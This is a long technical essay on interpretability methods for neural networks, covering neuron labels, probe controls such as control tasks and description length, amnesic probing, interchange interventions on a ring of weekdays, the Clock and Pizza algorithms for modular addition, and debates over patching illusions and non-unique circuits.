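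These results don't contradict those of Heap and colleagues. Klotz and colleagues compared trained and untrained SAEs on trained image models, so their tests show that the SAE has learned something about the activations, but not whether the image model had to learn anything first. The method also requires people to choose the attributes beforehand. This prevents the labeller from fitting a familiar concept to the feature afterwards, but it means the method can't detect concepts that nobody thought to mark.

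### Labels for single neurons

Some researchers now think the field gave up on single neurons too early. The standard example of a neuron with unrelated triggers was one in the image model InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic cited this neuron in 2023 when turning to SAEs.

In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that researchers had misread such cases. According to the news summary *Media Monitor* (2026), he now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. He calls the essay's main claim, that most neurons are understandable, a working hypothesis. Chris Potts of Stanford called that claim little more than a hunch.

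If the claim is right, several problems with SAEs disappear. Neurons are already part of the network, so there is no dictionary size to choose and no second training run whose random seed could change the result. But neurons still need labels, and the labels can go wrong in the same ways. Someone who looks long enough can find a shape that cats and cars share, just as a labeller can find a phrase that fits 15 passages. The V-shape label becomes more convincing if the neuron also responds to V shapes that are neither cats nor cars.

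Cammarata makes one comparison that counts against wishful labelling. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were in a version with a better architecture and the same size and training data. If a researcher could make a label fit any neuron, both versions would have seemed easy to interpret, though the researcher still judges what is easy to interpret.

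The technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tests descriptions of neurons in the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Given a neuron's description, another model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. But the test used random text for comparison, so this result has the same limitation as the 0.97 score of the weekday feature, which missed most weekdays.

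Tigges and colleagues also ran a test that is harder to pass. They switched off a neuron, which made the model's predictions worse, then replaced its activity with values predicted from the neuron's description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage. A description that was vague about when or how strongly the neuron fires would repair much less. The result concerns strong activity, which they found easier to describe and more important to the model than weak activity.

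In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates neurons and what they add to the network's output. They tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' output to other layers. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This is compatible with the older observation that many neurons respond to unrelated inputs, because a neuron can be active for different reasons each time and still add only one concept at a time.

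One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" when the text is about either the password-cracking program John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs have little in common, and the neuron's automated label, which describes only when it is active, doesn't mention John. A labeller who reads only the inputs could conclude that the neuron has no coherent role, even though its output is simple.

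A network's neurons may also be too numerous to explain a prediction one label at a time. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons give as sparse a description as SAE features do. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neurons they studied in one model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on added error to 23 models and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many per token as the smallest.

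The usefulness of the labels is a separate question. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) used neurons, chosen partly by their automated descriptions, to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search or a search for similar passages, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples.

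## Controls for probes

Probes are classifiers trained on labelled examples. The researcher names the categories before training, which avoids the labelling problem but also means that finding the expected categories is not evidence about the network. A probe trained on the seven days of the week has seven outputs whatever the network represents, so any evidence has to come from its accuracy.

High accuracy can also mislead. The probe may have learned the task from its training examples, relying little on what the network computed. It may only be recognising words, since the network receives the word "Monday" as input and that word gives the day. Even if the activations contain the information, the network may not use it.

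### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test of how much a probe can learn by itself. They probed ELMo, a language model from 2018, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. The procedure has four steps:

1. List every distinct word in the text.
2. Give each word one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random, with the same frequencies as in the real data. "Dog" might become a preposition.
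3. Relabel the whole text accordingly, so that "dog" is a preposition every time it occurs.
4. Train the same kind of probe on the same activations with the new labels, and test it.

The new labels have nothing to do with grammar, so the probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. They compared a linear probe with a small neural network that had one hidden layer:

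| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger neural network is the most accurate probe by a small margin, but it is the least selective. It learned an arbitrary list of labels almost as well as the real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Dropout, then the most popular way to constrain a probe, didn't reliably help.

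The ranking of layers can also reverse when they are compared by selectivity instead of accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, so the probe relies more on word identity there.

For the weekdays, selectivity would be close to zero, because naming the day from the token "Monday" and doing the control task both require only recognising one of seven words. A circular probe has a similar weakness. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, a linear probe can nearly always map seven averages to a circle in any order, so it should fit a scrambled week about as well as the real one. A more informative probe would use text that implies a day without naming it, such as "the day after Monday".

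The random labels have to imitate the shortcut the researcher is worried about. *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026) used plain random labels, which left the control probe near chance. According to the paper, such a control doesn't measure how much a probe can memorise. Subtracting the control probe's accuracy also changed almost nothing. On one group of tasks, a layer raised accuracy by 26.71 points and selectivity (accuracy minus control accuracy) by 26.70.

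*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tested probes that predict whether an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning would help it reach the right answer when inserted elsewhere. Activations from early in the reasoning helped more often, so the likely shortcut was to predict from position alone. One control shuffled the labels only among activations at the same position. All 50 probes had a higher AUC than this control, by an average of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B. The AUC is the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one.

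Other probes of large models fail such controls. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested whether neural-network probes could read an object's colour from the activations of six models. In every model, the right answer was among the probe's top ten guesses at least 82% of the time, but the control probe did as well or better. On a task about broader categories (such as "animal" for "dog"), however, the probe had a selectivity of 0.74 in one Gemma model.

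Low selectivity does not show that information is absent. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), selectivity for two properties of sentence structure rose steadily as the model learned but stayed negative, because memorising words was easier than reading the structure. The test data for tasks about short word sequences contained no sequence from the training data, so the control probe could not rely on memorised sequences. Its score was negative, which made selectivity higher than the real probe's score.

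High selectivity supports the first of the four claims, that the information is present, because it means the probe is less likely to have learned the task itself instead of decoding information already in the network. It doesn't show that the information has a particular shape.

### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure both how well a probe performs and how much effort it takes to get that performance from it. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible.

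If a probe assigns probability p to the correct label, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. A label with probability 0.5 takes 1 bit, and one with probability 0.99 takes about 0.014. Without a probe, sending one of 45 equally likely tags requires log₂ 45, or about 5.5, bits.

Bob doesn't have Alice's probe, so the total must include the cost of the probe. The easier of the two methods does this indirectly:

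1. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels at the full price.
2. Alice and Bob each train the same probe on those labels.
3. Alice uses its predictions to send the labels up to 0.2% of the data.
4. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue with 0.4%, 0.8% and so on, until Bob has all the labels.

The description length is the total number of bits sent. Memorising takes many bits because a memorised list doesn't help predict the labels of words that haven't come up yet. If all nouns lie in one region of the activation space, a probe can learn this from a few examples, and the labels of most later nouns then take few bits to send. In the other method, Alice sends the probe's weights as well as the labels, so a complicated probe takes more bits.

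Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment with a larger neural-network probe. On ELMo's initial word vectors, which don't depend on context, the probe was more accurate for the random tags (96.3%) than for the real ones (93.7%). This makes sense, because a random tag depends only on the word, while a real tag can also depend on context, as with "love", which can be a noun or a verb. But the description length, which is the amount of data needed to send the tags, was 302 kilobits for the random tags and 173 for the real ones. In the next layer the figures were 515 and 96. When they tried ten versions of the probe on the initial word vectors, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight, and description length was shorter for the real ones in all ten.

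Researchers still use the method. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) uses it because the accuracy of ordinary probes depends so much on their settings. A short description supports the first claim and a little of the second, since it shows that the network organises the information in a way that is easy to learn from. Seven separate groups and a ring could both have short descriptions, so a short description doesn't show which of them the network has.

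### Untrained networks and word embeddings

Untrained networks and static embeddings are also useful null comparisons for probes. Hewitt and Liang fed ELMo's word vectors into an untrained network and got a part-of-speech accuracy of 96.3%, almost the same as the 96.6% for ELMo's second layer. Selectivity separated them better (20.6 for the untrained network against 31.4 for ELMo's second layer). Description length also separated trained from untrained networks in Voita and Titov's version of this comparison. The trained network's first layer was only about two points more accurate (97.8% against 95.7%), but encoding the labels took 53% more bits with the untrained network.

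In some of these comparisons, probes do much better on a large trained model than on a randomised one. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) trained probes to tell true statements about animals from false ones. Four kinds of probe had an AUC of 1.0 on Llama-3.1-8B and between 0.50 and 0.58 on a randomly initialised copy. This differs from the result for sentiment in the randomised BERT, probably because single words can reveal sentiment, while the truth of a statement depends on how its words combine.

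*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) compared BERT with fastText, a set of static word embeddings, in eleven languages. In English, identifying a word's part of speech takes 3.61 bits on average. The best probe on fastText left 0.39 bits of uncertainty and the best probe on BERT left 0.23, so the words alone supplied most of the information. In six of the languages, BERT did no better than fastText.

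A stricter test uses examples whose wording suggests the wrong answer. In *Structured but Silent* (2026), probes on Llama 3.1 8B predicted which capabilities a request called for. On 220 requests with misleading wording, the probes were right 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for classifiers that used short word sequences or sentence embeddings. Passing such a test supports a stronger form of the first claim, that the network contains information that these simpler methods can't get from the text.

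### Whether the most accurate probe is the right one

Pimentel and colleagues objected to the whole idea of preferring simple or selective probes. If the question is how much information the activations R contain about a property T, the natural measure is mutual information:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the property, in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the activations are known. A real probe leaves at least that much uncertainty, so it can only underestimate the mutual information. The best probe gives the closest estimate, even if that probe is complicated. On this view, it is a "false dichotomy" to ask whether the activations encode the property or the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues also ask why we should penalise a probe for memorising, given that people learn much of a language by memorising words.

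They accept the awkward consequence that the activations contain exactly as much information about the property as the sentence does. Different sentences almost always produce different activations, so in principle one could reconstruct the sentence from the activations. A perfect probe could read "Wednesday" from the activations on "two days after Monday" even in most untrained networks, so its success would be evidence only about the text.

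Their own results also depend on how easily a probe can extract the information. In theory, BERT can't contain less information about a word's part of speech than fastText, because the word is recoverable from BERT's activations. Yet their estimates for several languages were lower for BERT. They attribute this to limited training data and call for a rigorous definition of "ease of extraction". Voita and Titov's description length is one candidate, since it counts both the remaining uncertainty and the effort of learning.

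*Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020), a later paper by some of the same researchers, rejects both judging by accuracy alone, which has the consequence just described, and judging by simplicity alone. If only simplicity counts, the best representation for part-of-speech tagging is a code that gives each word its own number and nothing else, and even random vectors nearly always beat BERT. The paper recommends plotting accuracy against complexity and reporting the probes that no other probe beats on both. It also recommends harder tasks, such as working out the whole grammatical structure of a sentence, where BERT's advantage over static embeddings was much larger.

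The dispute has since narrowed. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* distinguishes whether information is present, whether a linear probe can extract it, and how much complexity extracting it requires. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) accepts that some nonlinear probes are useful and examines which kinds are principled. The choice between linear and nonlinear probes sometimes hardly matters. *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026), which probed several language models for misconceptions, found that a two-layer probe's F1 score was never more than 0.012 above a linear probe's.

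For structural matches, simple probes are usually the better choice. An analyst who says that a network represents weekdays normally means that the information is in a form later layers could easily use, not just that someone could work out the day from the activations with enough effort.

### New data and SAE probes

A probe can pass all these tests and still rely on something that merely accompanies the property in one dataset. To check for this, researchers can train the probe on one source and test it on another where the two don't occur together. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) did this with probes that graded the writing of language learners. The probes' average agreement with human grades, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.587 on familiar collections of texts to 0.379 on new ones, and their lead over a simple baseline shrank from 0.141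 to 0.043. The researchers conclude that the probes had partly learned to recognise languages and topics.

Probes for truth have a similar problem. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) describes earlier work in which such probes transferred between similar tasks but failed on different ones. It adds that the directions for different tasks are nearly perpendicular. Unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are usually nearly perpendicular, so the probes seem to detect several separate properties instead of one general "truth".

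The analyst could train the circular weekday probe without one day, such as Sunday. If the activations themselves contain the ring, the probe should place Sunday between Saturday and Monday. A probe trained with the days assigned to scrambled positions on the circle should usually get the missing day's assigned position wrong.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested whether probes built from SAE features generalise better than ordinary probes, as one might expect because each feature is supposed to stand for a single concept. For each of 113 yes-or-no tasks, the researchers trained a linear classifier on the 16 or 128 SAE features from Gemma-2-9B whose average activity differed most between the two answers. They then compared choosing from five ordinary methods with choosing from those five plus the SAE probe, using separate validation data to pick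 the best method for each task. The SAE probe was picked in 14 tasks, but adding it as an option slightly lowered average performance on the test data.

SAE probes were no more useful than plain linear probes when training data were scarce, when one answer was much rarer than the other, or when some labels were wrong, and they generally did worse on new kinds of data. One feature, with a label about living rooms, had an AUC of 0.99 at detecting the phrase "living room" in English sentences. Its AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations because the feature wasn't active on the French phrase at all.

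The study also shows how a weak baseline can make a method look successful. With only the last token of each text, SAE probes outperformed ordinary probes on 2.2% of the datasets. When Kantamneni and colleagues gave the SAE probes every token, the figure rose to 19.6% on a sample of 60 datasets. It fell to 8.7% when they gave the ordinary probes every token too.

Some SAE features helped expose shortcuts. One had an AUC of 0.82 at telling AI-written text from human text, but it responded mainly to punctuation, and the AI-written texts in the dataset ended with a full stop more often. The researchers also found this pattern using an ordinary probe.

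Messy data doesn't fully explain the gap. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), where researchers created the true features and therefore knew them, plain probes had an average F1 score of 0.974 and the best SAE about 0.88. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) found that both plain probes and SAEs fail on new combinations of familiar concepts when there are more concepts than dimensions. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) found that SAE features in image models usually generalised better than the original activations, so the result for language models may not hold for all models.

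An analyst who can identify the day of the week from seven SAE features has little reason to think that the network uses those features, because a plain probe would probably do at least as well without them. Success on new data is evidence that the information is present in a general form, but it doesn't show that the network uses it.

### Removing the property

To test for use, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, remove the property and see whether the network gets worse at its normal task:

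1. Train a linear probe for the property and remove the directions it uses from the activations.
2. Train a new probe on what is left and remove its directions too. Repeat until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common label.
3. Let the network continue from the altered activations and measure its performance.
4. Remove the same number of random directions instead, to see how much damage any removal of this size would do.
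5. Add the correct labels back and retrain the layers that follow. If performance recovers, the loss of the property is enough to explain the damage.

Elazar and colleagues applied this to BERT's last layer. Removing broad parts of speech cut the accuracy of its word predictions from 94.1% to 61.9%, while removing random directions cut it to 89.7%. Removing phrase boundaries did not hurt the predictions, even though a probe could detect whether a word began a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing. In these tests, BERT's input included the words it was predicting. When the researchers masked those words, removing phrase boundaries did slightly more damage than removing random directions, so the information may have been slightly useful there.

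This procedure can remove too much. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for three properties. For two of them, removing random directions reduced accuracy more than removing the probe's directions. They then tried a more precise method, which removes one direction per category, based on the difference between that category's average activation and the average of the rest. For broad parts of speech, this method removed 12 directions instead of 240, and accuracy fell by 7 points instead of 21. Removing random directions now had almost no effect on accuracy. BERT still seems to use parts of speech, but much of the original drop came from losing other information.

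*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that removing a single direction can have the opposite problem. Suppose a network stores the same value y twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that copy disables the probe, but a new probe can read the second. If the network also uses the second copy, its performance won't change, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that it doesn't depend on y.

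Jiang found this pattern in small models that tracked, for example, whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even. After one direction was removed, a newly trained probe was usually as accurate as before. In one pretrained model, removing one direction lowered accuracy on the odd-or-even task by only 0.02%, but removing every direction that a linear probe could use destroyed nearly all of it. Researchers who remove a property should therefore train a new probe to check that the property is gone.

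Even that check covers only linear information. *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026) studied models of atoms and molecules, and removed the part of their representations that a linear method could predict from chemical composition. A linear probe then explained none of the variation in average atomic mass, which depends only on composition, but a nonlinear probe explained between 68% and 95% of it. A network's later layers are also nonlinear, so they might recover a property that linear probes can no longer find.

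Among these controls, only removal gives evidence for the third claim, about use, and it supports only part of that claim. If a researcher removed all information about the day from the activations on "two days after Monday", the network would presumably fail to answer "Wednesday" whether it moved round a ring or added numbers, because both methods need the starting day. To test whether the network uses the ring, the researcher has to change only the day's position on it, as an interchange intervention tries to do.

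## Causal tests that put the structure at risk

Moving a day to a new position on the ring is a stricter test than removing it, because the researcher can predict which answer the network should give. Suppose a network uses the ring to answer "two days after Monday". If a researcher moves Monday to Thursday's position, the answer should change from Wednesday to Saturday, and any other answer would count against the interpretation. If the researcher only removed Monday, almost any wrong answer would fit the interpretation.

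### What each intervention could refute

The table lists four kinds of intervention, from the least specific prediction to the most specific:

| Intervention | What the researcher does | Prediction for "two days after Monday" | What a failure would refute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Removes the ring from the activations | The network stops answering reliably | The network needs the ring |
| Steering | Adds a direction for Thursday | Answers to do with Thursday become more likely | The direction affects the output as its label suggests |
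| Interchange intervention | Replaces Monday's position with Thursday's | The answer becomes Saturday | The answer depends on the day stored in the ring |
| Intervention on the shape | Rotates all the days by the same angle, or moves them off the ring | Every answer shifts by the same number of days | The order and shape of the ring matter |

An ablation can succeed for the wrong reason, because damage of any kind tends to make a network worse. Steering tests a predicted direction of change, but researchers can try several strengths until one works. An interchange intervention is harder to pass by luck. In a weekday task, an intervention that only scrambled the answer among the six other days would produce the predicted day about one time in six.

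A successful interchange intervention may not test the shape. Replacing Monday's position with Thursday's would work even if the seven days were out of order, as long as each had its own position. A rotation tests the order, because turning the ring by three-sevenths of a circle (about 154 degrees) shifts all seven days by exactly three only if they lie in calendar order. If the rotation instead changed each answer to one of the other six days at random, all seven would be right about once in 280,000 tries.

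### Rotating the ring of weekdays

Engels and colleagues used 49 questions, one for each pairing of a day of the week with an interval of one to seven days. Mistral 7B answered 31 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. GPT-2 also has a ring of weekdays, but it answered only 8 correctly, compared with 7 expected from guessing. A network can therefore have the ring without being able to use it for this task.

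The researchers trained a circular probe on the five leading principal components of the activations on the day's name. They then set the activation's position on the circle to that of a different day and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all the questions, because a second copy of the original day elsewhere in the activation could have interfered. They did this for all six other days.

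At layer 8 of Mistral, the model now favoured the new answer over the old one by about 13 to 1 on average.

To depend less on the circular probe, the researchers repeated the test in a plane they had found earlier by clustering SAE directions. The odds at layer 8 fell to about 7 to 1. But when they applied the layer-8 settings to layer 6, this plane still gave odds of about 10 to 1, while the original probe had no effect. The SAE plane therefore seems less of a by-product of fitting a probe to one layer, although the researchers had chosen it because it showed a ring.

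Engels and colleagues also moved the activation to points that no ordinary question produces. They tried 100 angles, at distances up to twice the ring's radius from its centre, and recorded which day Mistral then ranked highest. They concluded that the angle encodes the day.

These results are good evidence that Mistral takes the named day from the ring. But a network that read "Thursday" from the ring and then added two, as Feucht and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B, would also answer "Saturday". To tell the two methods apart, a researcher has to intervene on something that differs between them. One example is the sum 14 (8 + 6) for six months after August, which has no place on a ring of twelve months.

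Engels and colleagues also found that "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday in Mistral, and "very late on Monday" towards Tuesday. This suggests a continuous scale of time rather than the separate states that Gupta and colleagues favoured.

### One circle, two algorithms

Modular addition shows how networks can use the same circle for different calculations. Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. On a clock face the fixed number is 12, so 10 + 5 gives 3. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to do this with 59 instead of 12. One network had ordinary attention, which lets a transformer vary how much it takes from each token. The other had constant attention, so it always combined the two numbers in the same way. Both learned to place the numbers on circles.

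If w is the angle between consecutive numbers, the number a lies at (cos wa, sin wa). The algorithm that Zhong and colleagues call the Clock adds the two angles, which requires multiplying coordinates:

cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

Their alternative, the Pizza, takes the midpoint between the two numbers:

midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The part in the large brackets is a direction that depends only on the sum. All pairs with the same answer therefore have midpoints on one line through the centre, and the network only has to identify which line, or slice of the pizza, a midpoint is on. The factor in front gives the distance from the centre. The method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other, because this factor is then zero. On a clock face, for example, the pairs 1 and 7 and 2 and 8 both have their midpoint at the centre, although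 their sums are 8 and 10.

The two algorithms give different scores to a possible answer c:

Clock: cos w(a + b − c)

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos w(a + b − c)

The Clock always gives the correct answer a score of 1, while the Pizza gives it a lower score the farther apart the two inputs are on the circle. Zhong and colleagues measured how little a network's score for the correct answer depended on the difference between the inputs, from 0 to 1, where 1 means no dependence. The measure was 0.17 with constant attention, as expected if the network used the Pizza, and 0.85 with ordinary attention, as expected if it used the Clock.

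They also measured how the output responded to small changes in the position of each input. The Pizza uses only the sum of the two positions, so changing either one should have the same effect. The Clock multiplies the positions, so the effects should usually differ. The cosine similarity between the two effects was 0.99 with constant attention and 0.33 with ordinary attention.

Finally, they kept a single circle and removed the rest of the embeddings. In the network with constant attention, accuracy fell to zero for pairs of numbers at particular distances from each other, while in the network with ordinary attention, accuracy didn't depend on the distance. The network with constant attention normally avoids this weakness by using several circles with different spacings, since two numbers that are opposite on one circle needn't be opposite on another. Its accuracy was 32.8% with one circle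 and 91.4% with three.

The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in that network's scores on each single circle. The Clock formula was the wrong algorithm but still explained about 75%. Someone who had considered only the Clock might have accepted 75% as a good fit.

Two papers from 2025 argue that the algorithms are less different than they seem. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) see both as versions of one procedure, modelled on the Chinese remainder theorem. By that theorem, the remainders after division by 7 and by 13 determine any whole number from 0 to 90. If the remainders are 3 and 10, for example, the number must be 10. Similarly, each circle in the network narrows the answer to a group of candidates that are close together on that circle, and several circles together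 identify a single answer.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the Clock doesn't occur naturally. They examined the inputs to the first layer of neurons after attention, where a Clock should already have placed the sum on a circle. In one of Zhong and colleagues' own Clock networks, these inputs instead formed a filled disc, like the midpoints in the Pizza. They then trained 703 networks with constant attention and 703 with ordinary attention, and found that the neurons' preferred inputs were distributed very similarly in both. When they applied Zhong and colleagues' two measures to many networks, the results for the two designs overlapped, so neither measure could always distinguish them.

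The disc is the strongest part of this argument. The overlap is less surprising, because Zhong and colleagues had already found that a network's width also affects which algorithm it learns, so a network with ordinary attention does not necessarily learn the Clock algorithm. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the two designs are very close on all the measures, but in their table they describe the difference in the response to the two inputs as very strong. The networks may therefore share a general method but differ in degree.

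Both algorithms start from the circle of numbers, so the circle alone can't settle the dispute between them. It gives a likelihood ratio of about 1. The informative tests concerned numbers on opposite sides of the circle and the response to small changes, where the algorithms make different predictions.

### Patches that open a dormant pathway

Interchange interventions, which researchers also call activation patching, can produce the predicted answer in a way the network never normally uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show this with a network that copies its input x to its output y through three units:

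(h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x)

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

Only h₃ carries the input to the output. The output does not depend on h₁, and h₂ is always zero, although changing h₂ would change the output.

Suppose the input is 1 and a researcher patches in activity from a run with input 5. Patching h₃ changes the output to 5, as it should. Suppose the researcher instead patches along the diagonal between h₁ and h₂. The two runs differ by 4 in h₁ and by 0 in h₂, so this patch adds half of 4, or 2, to each unit. The units become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5. This patch also gives the correct output, although the network never uses h₁ or h₂ to produce its output.

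Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2, on the task of working out who received something. They patched between sentences that named the two people in opposite orders and measured how far the patch reduced the model's preference for the right name, with 100% meaning that the preference disappeared on average. Replacing the activity of a whole layer of 3,072 neurons gave −8%, a slight increase in that preference. But patching a single direction within that layer gave 46.7%. They found this direction with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output as desired.

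The layer passes on only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 independent directions among its neurons have no effect on the rest of the network. When the researchers removed this ineffective part from the learned direction, its effect fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. They repeated the check on a direction learned in the running total that passes between layers. Its effect was 140.7% before the removal and 127.5% after, so they accepted it as a direction the model uses.

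Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this check also rejects good directions. In the three-unit network, h₃ plainly carries the input, but part of its direction has no effect on the output because raising h₃ by 2 and lowering h₂ by 1 cancel out. When they removed that part, the patch gave 1.8 instead of 5.

That figure depends on Wu and colleagues not stretching the direction back to length 1 after the removal shortened it. With the original length restored, the patch gives 5 again, but so does the same check on the misleading diagonal. Without restoring it, the diagonal gives 2.6 and so looks better than h₃. The check therefore can't distinguish the good direction from the misleading one in this network, which has only one output. It can be more informative in GPT-2, where the layer has 768 outputs.

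Wu and colleagues also point out that the learned direction in GPT-2's neurons changed the predicted name in at most 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several parts of a network often contribute to one signal, and that three contributions of this size would be enough to change the prediction.

The remaining disagreement is partly about the word "illusion". Wu and colleagues don't think such effects are illusions, because the effects are facts about how the network responds. But a researcher who wants to know whether a ring or a set of clusters matters needs to know what the network does with ordinary text. The −8% for the whole layer is strong evidence that this layer doesn't normally supply the order of the names. Makelov and colleagues admit that the layer could contain two real signals that cancel out, but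 they find it implausible that so many layers would.

### Why a part can have more effect than the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain when patching part of an activation can have a larger effect than patching all of it. If a researcher splits an activation into perpendicular parts and patches each separately, the effects add up to approximately the effect of patching the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts move the output in the opposite direction.

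The size of the possible excess depends on the angle θ between the direction in which the input changes the activation and the direction to which the output responds. If these directions are the same for all inputs, the largest effect of a single direction, divided by the effect of the whole, is approximately:

½ (1 + 1/cos θ)

This is 1 when the directions coincide, 1.5 at 60 degrees and 3.4 at 80 degrees. Since directions in a high-dimensional space are often nearly perpendicular, the excess can be large. At exactly 90 degrees, the whole has no effect but a direction halfway between the two still has one, as with the dormant pathway.

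DAS usually rewards larger effects, so it tends to find these directions. On CausalGym, a benchmark for such methods, it typically scores two to three times as high as patching the whole activation. Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the training objective, so that DAS aimed for the effect the network itself produces. The direction that Makelov and colleagues accepted also has some excess, scoring 140.7% against 123.6% for the whole activation. The extra 17 points aren't additional evidence for that direction, though they don't make it wrong.

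The ring of weekdays looks better by this standard. Engels and colleagues fitted their probe to the activations rather than to the effect of the intervention, and in early layers, changing the ring had almost as much effect as changing the whole activation.

### Incompatible explanations that pass the same tests

Even without a dormant pathway, more than one explanation may pass a causal test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough to check every possibility. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

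A search for circuits found 85 that each reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly. When these circuits were then interpreted, there were on average about 536 ways to assign logical operations to a circuit's neurons that were consistent with their activity.

They then started from two algorithms, one that computes "A or B, but not both" and one that computes "A and not B, or B and not A", and looked for each in the network. They scored each possible match by interchange accuracy, the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. Both algorithms reached 100%, in a combined total of 159 different places.

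The median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match between an algorithm and a set of neurons.

XOR is an extreme case because its two binary inputs have only four combinations, so an explanation has few chances to fail. When the researchers trained one network on several logical operations at once, the number of explanations fell, but it stopped falling after four operations. Larger networks trained on richer tasks might therefore allow fewer explanations. But a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 perfect circuits in its final layers alone.

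Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation needs to be unique. Several explanations can be equally useful if they only have to predict or control a network. They also suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring a causal reason for leaving out any part of the network. Uniqueness matters for structural matches because the claim that a network calculates with a ring implies that it doesn't calculate in some other way. A perfect interchange score supports that claim only to the extent that explanations based on other ways of calculating would have scored lower.

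### How flexible the map may be

Such a test requires an alignment map, which translates activations into the variables of the proposed algorithm and back. In the simplest case, the map picks out a direction. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) reports that sufficiently complex maps made nearly perfect alignment possible in every network, including those that couldn't do the task. A high score was then no evidence for the algorithm, because it was just as likely in a network that had not learned one. A flexible map can perform the computation itself, much as a large probe can memorise its labels.

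Geiger and colleagues, who developed DAS, allow only linear maps, which amount to choosing new coordinates for the activations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* gives some support for this restriction. Linear maps came close to perfect alignment only in the fully trained network, and their scores roughly followed how well the network did the task. The restriction is still an assumption about the network, and DAS will miss any variable that the network stores in a non-linear form.

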